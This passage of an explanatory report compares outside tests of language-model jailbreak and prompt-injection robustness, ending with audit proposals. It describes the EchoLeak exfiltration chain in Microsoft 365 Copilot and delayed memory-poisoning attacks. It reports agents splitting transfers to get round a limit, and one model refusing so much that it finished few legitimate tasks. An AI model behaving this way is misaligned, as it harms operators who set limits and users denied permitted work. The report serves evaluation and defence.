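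The exact percentages in Cisco's results deserve less trust than the large differences. Conley and Chang used the verdicts recorded in Cisco's data without rechecking them, and gave no error rates for the judge. They also calculated margins of error as if every attack were independent, although each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average. With only about 97 conversations per model, the difference between Claude Opus 4.5 (11.2%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (13.4%) could easily be due to chance.

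*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same Cisco team, tested eight open-weight models. Help Net Security reports that attacks succeeded two to ten times as often in conversations as with single prompts. That makes the general pattern more believable, but both findings come from Cisco.

### Prompt injection rates for many companies

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, ranks models on 17 benchmarks, including one for prompt injection. The news site iAfrica reports that attackers allowed up to 15 attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, and that Anthropic's models did slightly worse. The rate for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. The Bulgarian news site Fakti reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

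Google's first place is surprising, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the earlier public competition. The paper on that competition, by Dziemian and colleagues, has co-authors from several of Google's rivals but none from Google. Google's later success on a Gray Swan test makes it less likely that the competition favoured those rivals.

iAfrica also reports that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, pointed out that companies hosting such a model themselves want reasonable protection built into it. A company that downloads Nemotron has to supply any outer safeguards itself, and the 94.3% suggests that it should.

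### Tests by governments

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts take to jailbreak a system. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Xander Davies said the team had jailbroken every leading system it tested, but some had become much harder to break. Over six months, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. The time also varied by subject. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting other harmful content took 10 minutes.

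For a strong model, the time experts take to break it is more informative than a count of successful attacks. If two models both have zero universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test, the count doesn't show which is stronger, but a model that takes experts 7 hours to break is clearly doing better than one that takes 10 minutes. However, the time also depends on who the experts are. A different team might need 2 hours or 20, and that wouldn't show whether the first team had made a mistake.

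Davies also found that general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation between models in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). This fits the weak correlations Ren and colleagues found for jailbreak tests. Davies credits the improvements in resistance to work on safeguards.

The institute's finding that every system breaks is consistent with FAR.AI's two zeros. Its experts could adapt their attacks for hours, whereas Timm and colleagues left out every method that revises an attack in response to the target. They expect such methods to work best against the strongest models, but found them too expensive to run on this scale. One of the excluded methods, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, came from Davies and his colleagues. Davies was also discussing systems from the time of GPT-5, so his talk doesn't show whether the institute could break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

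Governments have also worked on public competitions. In spring 2025, the UK institute and Gray Swan invited people to attack AI agents built on 22 language models. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, a rate of about 3.4%. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, joined a later competition on prompt injection. That contest's success rate was similar, at 3.2%, but its goals and rules were different, so this doesn't mean that agents had made no progress.

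### How GPT-5.6 Sol can do well on one test and badly on another

Attackers with 15 tries succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20% of cases on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its test of the same model. These results can both be right because prompt injections and universal jailbreaks are different kinds of attack.

In FAR.AI's test, the user asks for dangerous information. However the user disguises the request, a successful reply has to contain something dangerous, and a safeguard can look for it. An injected instruction, by contrast, may only tell an agent to mark an email as read. Users ask for this every day, so a classifier that looks for weapons or malicious code won't detect it. The agent has to work out whose instruction it is.

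The definitions of success also differ widely. A universal jailbreak is a single attack that works on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker needs only one success in 15 tries and can use a different attack each time.

This difference alone could produce a large gap, even if both tests were about jailbreaks. Suppose a model had a 20% chance of complying with any harmful request under any of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks. No attack would come close to 75%, so the model would have no universal jailbreaks. But if the chances were independent, someone who tried 15 attacks on one request would succeed

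1 − 0.8^15 ≈ 96%

of the time. Sol's real jailbreak rates were probably much lower than 20%, but the example shows why "no universal jailbreaks" doesn't mean "no jailbreaks".

### Developers and outsiders on the same model

Ideally, a developer and an outsider would run the same attacks on the same model with the same settings, and readers could compare the two rates. There seems to be no published case of this for a leading model. These are the nearest matches:

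| Model | Developer's result | Outside result | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% with one try on Gray Swan's older benchmark | 0.5% of attempts in the public competition | On its rank, but not on the rate |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No successes in 200 attempts on a coding agent | No successes in about 6,000 attempts on an email agent | Yes, though the agents differ |
| GPT-5.5 | Robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors | 20.8% with 15 tries on Gray Swan's newer benchmark | Impossible to tell |
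| Gemini 3 Pro | "Our most secure model yet", with no success rate | 73.4% in Cisco's conversations | Impossible to tell |

Both results for Opus 4.5 come from tests that Gray Swan designed, so they aren't a good check on each other. The model did better than its rivals in both. The rates differ about ninefold, probably because the benchmark used what The Decoder calls "very strong" attacks. The competition's figure includes all contestants' attempts, even clumsy ones, and an attack counted as a failure if the user could tell what had happened.

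In an outside test of Opus 4.6, Willison (2026) reports that roughly 6,000 attempts to get past the defences of an email agent guarding a secret failed. The attempts weren't a random sample of what future attackers would try, so they don't establish that the true success rate is below about 0.05%, as a random sample of that size would. One better attacker could change the result completely. In Anthropic's own test of the same model operating a computer without safeguards, an attacker with 200 tries usually succeeded. Willison thinks developers' training is making injections much harder, but still wouldn't use an agent where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

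Google's claim about Gemini 3 is relative to earlier Gemini models. Cisco compared Gemini 3 with other companies' models and included no earlier Gemini models, so even a rate of 73.4% doesn't refute the claim. Checking it would require running the earlier models on the same test.

Gray Swan's tracker allows another rough comparison. In September, Anthropic reported that attackers with 15 tries succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 only 1.0% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark. By December, the tracker showed higher rates for Anthropic's models than for Gemini 4 Argon, which had a rate of 2.3%. The increase is more likely due to a change in the attacks than to greater vulnerability in Anthropic's newer models. The attacks also changed between July and September, when the rate for Opus 5 more than doubled.

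OpenAI's claim that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol" will be hard to check with the existing outside tests. FAR.AI's test couldn't confirm it because Sol already had no universal jailbreaks, so Astra could at best match it. An outsider would have to compare how often jailbreaks succeed on individual requests, or how long experts take to break each model.

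### How independent the outside tests were

None of these evaluators is fully independent on all four questions of payment, access, choice of method and publication:

| Test | Money and ties | Access to models | Who chose the attacks and judge | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | Non-profit that also tests models for developers | Developers' APIs | FAR.AI | Method and totals are public, but only vetted readers can get the full attacks |
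| Cisco's study | Sells security products | Developers' APIs | Cisco | Detailed success rates, but no full set of prompts |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Says it pays for the tests itself, but sells services to developers | Probably developers' APIs | Gray Swan, partly with Nvidia | Gray Swan says it controls its findings |
| UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak tests | Government body | Partly by working with developers | The institute | Times to jailbreak, but not the attacks behind them |
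| F5 Labs' leaderboard | Sells security products | Probably developers' APIs | F5 Labs | Monthly scores |

FAR.AI's leaderboard probably comes closest to an independent evaluation. FAR.AI needed only the access any customer can buy, although it showed the companies an unredacted version before publication so they could correct factual errors. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention that FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, also tests models for developers before release. They complain that non-disclosure agreements stop researchers from publishing the flaws they find. Anyone judging the leaderboard's independence would want to know which of the four companies are FAR.AI's clients.

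Gray Swan has closer ties to the companies it ranks. Its *Latest News* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as users of its platform, and PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* notes that Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. There is no sign that these ties affected the injection ranking. Google came first, and Nvidia, which helped develop 12 of the tracker's benchmarks, had the most vulnerable model.

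The UK institute depends more on developers' cooperation. Davies says his team has worked with most of the leading companies, including OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Working with a company can give government testers a better view of its safeguards than customers get, but the company can withdraw its help.

### Which results someone else has repeated

Nobody seems to have reproduced any of these results by rerunning the attacks. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers could try, because they can ask FAR.AI for the unredacted report. Anyone else would have to rebuild the attacks from descriptions that leave out the operational details.

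A different test supports some of FAR.AI's findings. In August, F5 Labs ranked Claude Fable 5 first on its CASI security score, with 98.0, and Grok 4.5 last, with 45.2. Both groups also found that Grok had become less secure overall since Grok 4.3, which F5 Labs had scored at 70.3. Using random attacks, FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks in the newer version, although the model's biology safeguards had improved. F5 Labs used its own test, so it didn't reproduce FAR.AI's results, but the agreement makes FAR.AI's findings about the most and least secure models more believable.

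Cisco's results also fit, but only loosely. The models it found most vulnerable in conversations came from xAI and Google, as FAR.AI's did, but they were earlier versions. All these tests may share a bias if they draw on the same publicly known tricks, because developers can train their models to resist those. Agreement between the tests would then be weak evidence of how well the models resist new attacks.

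The evaluations agree on the strongest and weakest models but not on those in between. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, while F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* gave the same model 65.4 and ranked it well below the top. GPT-5.5's safeguards may be stronger on dangerous subjects than on ordinary ones, or many attacks may work on it occasionally but none reliably. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

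F5 Labs' scores can also change a lot from month to month. Between two editions, the score for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B fell from 92.4 to 77.6. The model is open-weight, so the fall probably came from new attacks or some other change in the test, not from a change in the model. A buyer who compared two models using scores from different editions could easily have picked the weaker one.

Nobody seems to have repeated Cisco's test of the reasoning setting, although it would be one of the easier results to check while Grok 4.1 Fast remains available. The tracker is too new to expect a replication. The companies also keep releasing models. A later edition from F5 Labs ranks Grok 4.7 third, with a score of 93.3, so FAR.AI's 448 jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 are already a poor guide to the xAI model a customer would buy today.

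## What does red-teaming a particular deployment reveal that a generic benchmark does not?

Suppose the bookshop's owner picks a new model for her chatbot from one of these rankings. She gives it the shop's instructions, connects it to the order database and lets it answer the shop's email. The rankings come from generic benchmarks, which apply the same test to any model, so nobody has yet attacked the system her customers will use. She could find out how well that system resists attack by paying for deployment-specific red-teaming, in which testers attack one product as configured, with its own prompts, tools, data, permissions and safeguards.

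### What a generic benchmark does well

The ranking was still a sensible place to start. A generic benchmark tests every model under one protocol, whereas the owner could hardly afford to build her chatbot on ten models and hire people to attack each version. Some evidence also suggests that rankings carry over to new settings. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which beat the more robust models in Gray Swan's competition were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. A model near the bottom of such a ranking would probably be a weak choice for the bookshop too.

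A benchmark remains useful after a buyer has chosen a model. If the supplier updates the model and the attack success rate on an unchanged test rises from 2% to 9%, the update has probably made the model easier to attack. Repeating the test takes little work because someone else has already written the attacks and the judge.

Benchmark developers often deliberately leave products out. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a general benchmark for agents, runs every model in the same plain harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. The paper explains that commercial harnesses such as Claude Code change between releases, so nobody could reproduce a score after an update, and that the score would partly reflect the harness's engineering. Excluding products makes sense when comparing models, but the bookshop's owner needs to know whether the engineering around the model works,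 because it is part of what protects the shop.

### The same model in different products

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team had tested more than 100 of the company's generative AI products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) reports that applications built on the same model can be vulnerable to very different attacks. An attack that works on the bare model may fail against the finished product, and testers who look only at the model miss faults in the surrounding software. In one operation, the team found that a video-processing service used an outdated component, which could have let an attacker upload a malicious file and reach internal resources. Testing the model alone would not have found this flaw because it was in a separate part of the service.

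These lessons come from experience, and Microsoft chose which cases to describe. Other researchers have since changed one part of a system at a time and measured the effect. Chouldechova and colleagues write a system's reply to a request *P* as *L*(*P*; *φ*), where *φ* is the configuration, including the temperature and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). A benchmark estimates the success rate for one *φ*. The bookshop has a different *φ*, so its success rate could be about the same or very different.

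The system prompt can greatly affect how safely a model behaves. *Mind the GAP* (2026) examines cases in which a model refuses a harmful request in words while carrying it out with a tool. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made the forbidden tool call in 79.3% of the cases where it had refused in words, and a Claude model did so in 7.2%. With a system prompt that stressed safety, the rates for six models ranged from 1.0% to 31.3%. So if the owner tells her agent to use its tools whenever it can, she may undo some of the safety training behind the model's ranking.

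Whether the deployed model has tools also matters. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted whether it used its tools safely. In the worst cases, the gap between the two reached 66% of the requests refused in chat. Many jailbreak benchmarks score only what a model writes, so they are weak evidence about whether an agent will use its tools safely, for example when it can move money.

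*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares a model's behavior with and without tools in a simulated bank. The bank's rules allowed transfers of up to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. Without tools, the model refused a request to transfer $2,000, but when given the same prompt and a transfer tool, it made two transfers of $1,000.

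The requests were ordinary, not attacks, though some contained complications such as arithmetic or a claim that the transfer was only an internal adjustment. With tools, Llama 3.1 70B broke the rules or tried to in 85% of the requests described as internal adjustments and 63% of those with no complication. Mistral 7B did so in 76% and 0%, respectively.

The paper's abstract says that both models complied perfectly without tools, but its results show that Mistral suggested breaking the rules in up to 18% of requests of some kinds. Both models are also old and small by current standards, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to products sold today. The experiment is still a useful warning that a model that can state a rule correctly may break it once it has the tools to do so.

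Safeguards can also make a model more likely to refuse harmful tasks. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused such tasks in a basic agent set-up. After the researchers added a separate safety-reasoning step and an explicit option to refuse, both models refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks and still completed at least 93% of the ordinary ones. The researchers were testing their own method, so an independent test might well show less improvement.

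### How much the harness matters

Two studies from 2026 ran the same models in several real harnesses, and they seem to disagree. Kuang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRiskBench*, tried 450 indirect prompt injections on each of nine combinations of three models and three harnesses. They also recorded how often the agent finished the user's legitimate task while under attack:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, all harnesses | Tasks finished in Claude Code | Tasks finished in Codex | Tasks finished in OpenClaw |
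|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.8% | 72.2% | 69.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.1% | 77.3% | 68.9% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.4% | 73.3% | 26.9% | 30.0% |

Attack success rates differed by up to 54 percentage points between the models, while the averages for the three harnesses differed by only about 5. This supports using generic benchmarks, since it suggests that operators can achieve most of the possible reduction in attack success by choosing the right model.

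The table also shows task completion, which the owner would miss if she read only the attack success rates. Kuang and colleagues attribute Opus 5's low attack success rate partly to its cyber-safety mechanisms, which often refused or interrupted risky operations. In Codex and OpenClaw, the model finished less than a third of the legitimate tasks. An agent that resists nearly every attack is still of little use to the shop if it leaves most of the email unanswered.

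Opus 5 also has a serious weakness that its average attack success rate of about 4% doesn't show. Attacks that arrived through network content and aimed to delete or corrupt something important succeeded in 17 of 30 runs, including all ten in Claude Code. Those 17 were more than a quarter of the roughly 60 successes in all 1,350 runs against Opus 5. An operator whose agent reads web pages and can delete files should plan for a success rate closer to 57% than 4%, at least against attacks as strong as these.

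These attacks were stronger than average because Kuang and colleagues kept a case only if it succeeded in at least two of three trial runs on a baseline agent. The percentages are therefore better for comparing systems than for predicting how often an attack would succeed in an ordinary office. Even the comparison may put models that resemble the baseline at a disadvantage.

*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of the harness. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the system stops an attack earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.4 in Claude Code and 62.3 in Codex, a difference of about 23 points. Across the models tested in Claude Code, scores ranged from 22.7 to 58.7, a difference of 36 points.

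The two studies use different measures, but the kind of attack probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested delayed attacks, which plant an instruction in an agent's memory, a saved skill or a shared file for a later, harmless request to set off. The harness controls what an agent saves and reloads, so it affects these attacks more than it affects an instruction that the model reads and follows at once. Removing any essential step of the attack cut the success rate from 25.8% to 2.5% or less. An operator whose agent doesn't need to remember anything between conversations could remove one of those steps by turning off its memory.

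### Several parts failing together

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, depended on several components at once. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and their company's files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential information by sending an employee a single email. The employee didn't have to open it or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the attacker's email along with internal documents, follow the instructions hidden in the email, and produce an answer that caused the employee's software to send confidential data to the attacker.

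*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the theft to a series of failures. A classifier that screened for prompt injections missed the email. Copilot mixed text from an outsider with the company's private files. A filter meant to remove external links from answers missed some, and the chat window loaded outside images automatically. A security rule should have blocked the connection to the attacker, but it allowed connections to another Microsoft service that could pass the data on.

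A prompt injection benchmark would have tested only whether the model followed the hidden instructions. If it did so 5% of the time, the consequences would depend entirely on the other components. If the chat window had not loaded images automatically, the attacker would have needed the employee to click on a link. If Copilot had kept outsiders' emails away from internal files, the attacker might have had nothing to steal. Each component may also have seemed acceptable when its own developers tested it, since loading an image is normal for a chat window.

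Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that Aim's team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot to find the flaw. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, discovered further problems in May, and took about five months in all to resolve the flaw. Microsoft already had an experienced AI red team, but outsiders found the flaw first.

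EchoLeak is evidence that a theft was possible, but Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, and Reddy and Gujral report no sign that anyone had used it in a real attack. Aim sells AI security and benefited from the publicity, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

### Which harms, and whose

An operator also has to decide which successful attacks would matter to the business. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, shows how much information an average can leave out. CAISI used the AgentDojo benchmark to attack an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model is now only of historical interest, but the experiments illustrate the method well.

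In one experiment, CAISI chose five goals for the attacker. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the most elaborate was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate was much higher for some goals and much lower for others. CAISI points out that running a malicious program was easy and very damaging, while stealing files was harder but too serious to ignore.

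The average gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand, which would suit few operators. The bookshop's agent can't run programs, so the owner can ignore that result. She would care far more about customers' addresses and refunds, and refunds weren't among the five goals. CAISI had to add several harms that AgentDojo lacked, including mass data theft and automated phishing, and fix bugs in the existing scenarios.

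CAISI then tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate rose much less than it would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, so the attacks must have failed nearly every time for some goals or situations. The shop owner would want to know which ones, because an attacker can send her 25 emails for free.

Another CAISI experiment is evidence against the claim that every deployment needs its own attacks. The strongest existing attack on the agent succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on a sample of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on other office tasks, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other environments, which the red-teamers had not used to develop them. So the increase came from adapting the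 attacks to the model, and someone could attack the bookshop without learning much about it first.

The people using a product matter as well as the people attacking it. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the same model can do far more harm summarising patient records than helping with creative writing. With help from psychologists and doctors, their team has also tested how chatbots respond to users in distress. They argue that it is probably worse for a chatbot to produce harmful content for someone who asked innocently than for someone who worked hard to get it. Most adversarial benchmarks count only the failures that someone worked to cause.

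Sometimes what a generic benchmark leaves out matters little. When Microsoft's team tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well, even though the later stages of training had used only English. The team could not say whether this would hold for less common languages. But in another operation, a model usually refused harmful requests typed as text and often complied when the same instructions appeared in an image. A bookshop that accepts photographs of damaged books would need to test for this weakness, which a text-only benchmark would miss.

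### An invented example: the bookshop's refund agent

This example and its numbers are invented. A bookshop's agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and can issue refunds. The agent's supplier reports that 2% of attempts succeed on a generic prompt injection benchmark. The shop receives 3,000 emails a month, and the owner guesses that one in 100 contains hidden or disguised instructions to issue a refund the sender isn't owed.

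The expected number of undeserved refunds per month is

*n* × *a* × *p* × *r*,

where *n* is the number of emails, *a* is the share that are attacks, *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds, and *r* is the number of refunds that follow from each success. If the system allows only one refund per email, this comes to

3,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.6,

or about seven a year. With a limit of $50 per refund, the expected loss is at most $30 a month, which the owner might reasonably accept. In any one month, the chance of at least one undeserved refund is about 45% (1 − 0.98^30, if the attacks are independent).

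The benchmark supplied only the 2%. The other numbers depend on the shop, and changing them has a large effect:

| Situation | Attacks per month | Expected successes | Expected refunds | Expected loss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 limit, one refund per email | 30 | 0.6 | 0.6 | $30 |
| $50 limit, ten refunds per email | 30 | 0.6 | 6 | $300 |
| As in the first row, but word gets round that the shop is an easy target | 600 | 12 | 12 | $600 |
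| As in the first row, but attackers find a trick that works 40% of the time | 30 | 12 | 12 | $600 |

The owner can also change what the agent is allowed to do. If an employee has to approve each refund and catches nine out of ten bad ones, the 0.6 falls to 0.06. If refunds can go only to the card that paid for the order, an attacker can get free books but can't collect money for orders they never placed. Neither change would make the model more robust or improve its benchmark score.

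The 2% may also be wrong for this shop. An instruction to issue a refund looks less suspicious when the agent's job includes issuing refunds than when it only summarises email. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's normal work, but left the effect of that closeness to later research. Red-teamers could measure it for the bookshop by trying to get refunds.

They might also find failures that the benchmark doesn't test at all:

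- A customer falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, and the agent believes it. The email contains no injection, but the shop loses the same amount.

- An honest customer is owed $120, and the agent issues refunds of $50, $50 and $20 to get round the limit, much as one of the models did with the $2,000 bank transfer.

- The agent tells one customer another customer's address. No money moves, so the shop's accounts show nothing unusual.

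- An email persuades the agent to save a false note about the refund policy, and an ordinary request triggers the refund a month later.

- Two emails about one order arrive together, and the payment software refunds it twice.

- A customer writes "Please ignore my last email, I've found the book", and a safeguard blocks the message because it looks like a prompt injection.

The least reliable number in the calculation is probably the owner's guess that one email in 100 is an attack. No benchmark or red team can measure that rate. She could start estimating it by reading a sample of old emails, though customers had no reason to attack the agent before it existed.

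### What deployment-specific testing can't settle

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GreyZone* that when red-teamers find nothing wrong with a product, the result is as ambiguous as a low attack success rate for a model, because the testers may never have reached the weakness. For example, a team that knew only the older attacks on CAISI's agent could have written an honest but falsely reassuring report.

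Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that after finding a prompt that produces a harmful reply, a team may not know how likely that prompt, or a similar one, is to work again. Sending the prompt many times gives a rate for that prompt. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. But the rate for one email that a red-teamer wrote can't replace the *p* in the refund calculation, because *p* is an average over whatever real attackers will send.

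Results from red-teaming a deployment also go out of date quickly, because they may no longer hold after a change to any part of the product, such as the system prompt, the tools or the underlying model. Generic benchmark results have this problem only when the model changes.

Most of this work is confidential, too. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe five cases from more than 80 operations without naming the products. The secrecy is partly justified, as it is when developers withhold their attacks, but it means that customers often learn only that red-teaming took place. Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed the practice in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and found little agreement about what the term covers. They accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, but warn that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater".

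### Making the findings repeatable

Reproducing a deployment test is harder than re-running a benchmark, even for an authorized tester. The tester needs the same product version, tools, permissions and data, which may include real customers' orders. An attack can also change the system for the next tester. If the agent refunds an order, for example, the shop's accounts change, and the agent's memory may change too.

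GreyZone is an attempt to make red-teaming reproducible for a few real products. Zhou and colleagues took ten open-source agent applications, including an online shop, an email assistant and a banking assistant, and built 46 attack scenarios around them. They replaced outside services with controlled copies, such as a simulated Gmail, and wrote procedures to restore each application to its starting state. Other testers can then try their own attacks under the same conditions.

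In one GreyZone scenario, the attacker is a seller who can post a product review and tries to make a customer's shopping agent email the customer's private details to the seller. A program checks the outgoing email for real customer data and ignores the agent's own account of what it did. The researchers have so far tried only one automated red-teaming tool, Promptfoo, on two of the ten applications, so GreyZone doesn't yet show which tools find the most flaws. It does show that a test can include a product's own workflow and still be repeatable if the product is open and somebody builds a copy.

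The bookshop's owner can do something similar on a smaller scale by turning each finding into a regression test, which checks whether an old fault has come back. Suppose a red-teamer's email got the agent to issue an undeserved refund in 8 of 20 runs. The owner saves the email, a copy of the shop with invented customers, the agent's exact configuration, and a program that checks the accounts for the refund. After every change to the product, she restores the copy and reruns the test. She should record crashes and timeouts separately, because a run that ends before the agent reads the email doesn't show that the agent resisted it.

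If the attack fails in all 20 runs after a fix, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14% at 95% confidence, because 0.86^20 is about 0.05. She would need about 300 runs without a success to lower that upper bound to 1%. That many runs is practical for an automated test, which lets her estimate how often a known attack succeeds when the red-teamers gave her only an example of it.

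She should also save several rewordings of each attack and withhold some from whoever writes the fix. Otherwise, that person might block one phrase and leave the weakness in place. She should include some honest emails too, such as the one from the customer who found the book, so that a fix that blocks real customers fails the test.

Like other static tests, regression tests contain only attacks somebody has already thought of. Microsoft's team dealt with this by alternating rounds of attacks and fixes on its Phi-3 models. Dziemian and colleagues plan further competitions for the same reason. The bookshop can't run a competition, but its owner could rerun the saved tests after every small change and pay for new attacks when she gives the agent a new tool or raises the refund limit.

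## What would let outsiders check a robustness claim?

The bookshop's owner can rerun her saved tests because she kept everything required to run them. People who read a developer's attack success rate usually don't have that material. The developer could publish some of the missing details, such as the attempt budget, with almost no effort. Dangerous attacks should stay private, so checking them requires a trusted outsider with access to the system, funding and the right to publish the result.

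### A minimum record for a published rate

A developer could fit the details readers most need on one page. Most of these details follow from the conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing two rates. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends the AEF-1 standard, under which evaluators disclose who they are, what limits they accepted on access and publication, and whether they depend financially on the developer.

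Here is how the record might look for the 10% that the rival bookshop advertises. The entries are invented.

| What to report | The rival's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Version of 3 March, with the shop's own instructions and a temperature of 0.7 |
| Safeguards | Spoiler filter on |
| Attacker | A customer who can only type in the chat window, using tricks written before the test |
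| Goals | The endings of 100 novels, picked at random from the shop's catalogue |
| Attempt budget | One try per novel |
| Aggregation | Share of novels given away (10 of 100) |
| Judge and its errors | A language model that caught 36 of 40 real spoilers and wrongly flagged 8 of 160 safe replies in a check by hand |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 17%, before correcting for the judge's errors |
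| Who ran and paid for the test | The company that supplies the rival's chatbot |

The owner can now see that she should compare the 10% with the 5% of single tries that succeeded against her own chatbot. Comparing it with the 40% of novels that her attacker got in ten tries would flatter the rival. She can also correct for the judge, which has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05:

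(0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 0.06.

If the judge made mistakes at the same rate in the real test, nearly half of the ten apparent spoilers were false alarms. The rival's chatbot may be about as robust as hers, although the rival had its filter on and used different tricks.

The record should also include the conditions under which the rate stops applying. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to name the model version and safeguards it depends on, and to lapse when any of them changes. Outsiders can sometimes detect such a change without the developer's help. For example, the tool stampr-AI monitors public APIs for changes in a model's "fingerprint".

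An honest record can still mislead if the supplier tested ten versions of the chatbot and filled in the page only for the best one. Testers can guard against this through pre-registration, which means writing down their questions, measures and success criteria before they see any results. Someone outside the team needs to hold the dated plan. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators file such a plan before testing, justify any later changes, and report planned tests separately from exploratory ones.

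### Checking what can't be published

To check that the record's entries are true, somebody has to see the attacks and replies or run the test again, because nothing in the record itself proves that they are.

An outsider can keep a private set of attacks and try it on each new model, as Gray Swan does with its prompt injection benchmark. Developers can't train on attacks they have never seen. But testing a hosted model means sending the attacks to the developer's servers, so the set may not stay private for long. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. They also suggest adding canary data, distinctive pieces of text that help an auditor find out whether a model trained on the set. A canary can only reveal a leak after it has happened, and a developer who wanted to cheat could remove it before training. Even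 if the set never leaks, testing with it produces a new attack success rate and doesn't check the one the developer reported. The public also has to trust the holder that the attacks are good.

Stored transcripts let outsiders check the developer's own figure without access to the model. If the developer keeps every prompt, reply and verdict, a checker can recount the successful attacks, score the replies with another judge and look for crashed runs that the developer counted as resistance. The developer could also publish a hash of the file, a short code computed from its contents, on the day of the test. If anyone edits the file later, its hash will no longer match the published one.

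But a hash doesn't show that the file was complete to begin with. When outside investigators studied a security incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they had to ask how the company had compiled its data and then request a fuller set of transcripts. Transcripts also can't show how the model would have responded to a better attack.

A checker with controlled access can rerun the attacks without taking copies away. Companies planning a merger already use "clean rooms", where a few people examine trade secrets under supervision. The organisation OpenMined has tried out a similar approach in software with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, running evaluations on protected hardware so that neither side can see the other's secrets. So far they have used it only on small AI systems that weren't in commercial use.

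Controlled access is the only one of these arrangements that allows reproduction in the strict sense, but the model provided for testing may not be the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures of the two. Special access can also spoil a test. If the developer lifts its usual limits for an auditor's account, the auditor can't find out whether the developer would have banned an ordinary attacker after repeated suspicious questions.

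### Audits with different levels of assurance

Someone still has to appoint and pay the checker. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that evaluate models, propose regular audits of AI developers and define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost figures are their own very rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can still miss |
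|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Run private tests and limited red-teaming through an API, with safety classifiers on or off | Weaknesses that take sophisticated attacks to find, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Repeat a sample of the company's own tests and red-team extensively | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
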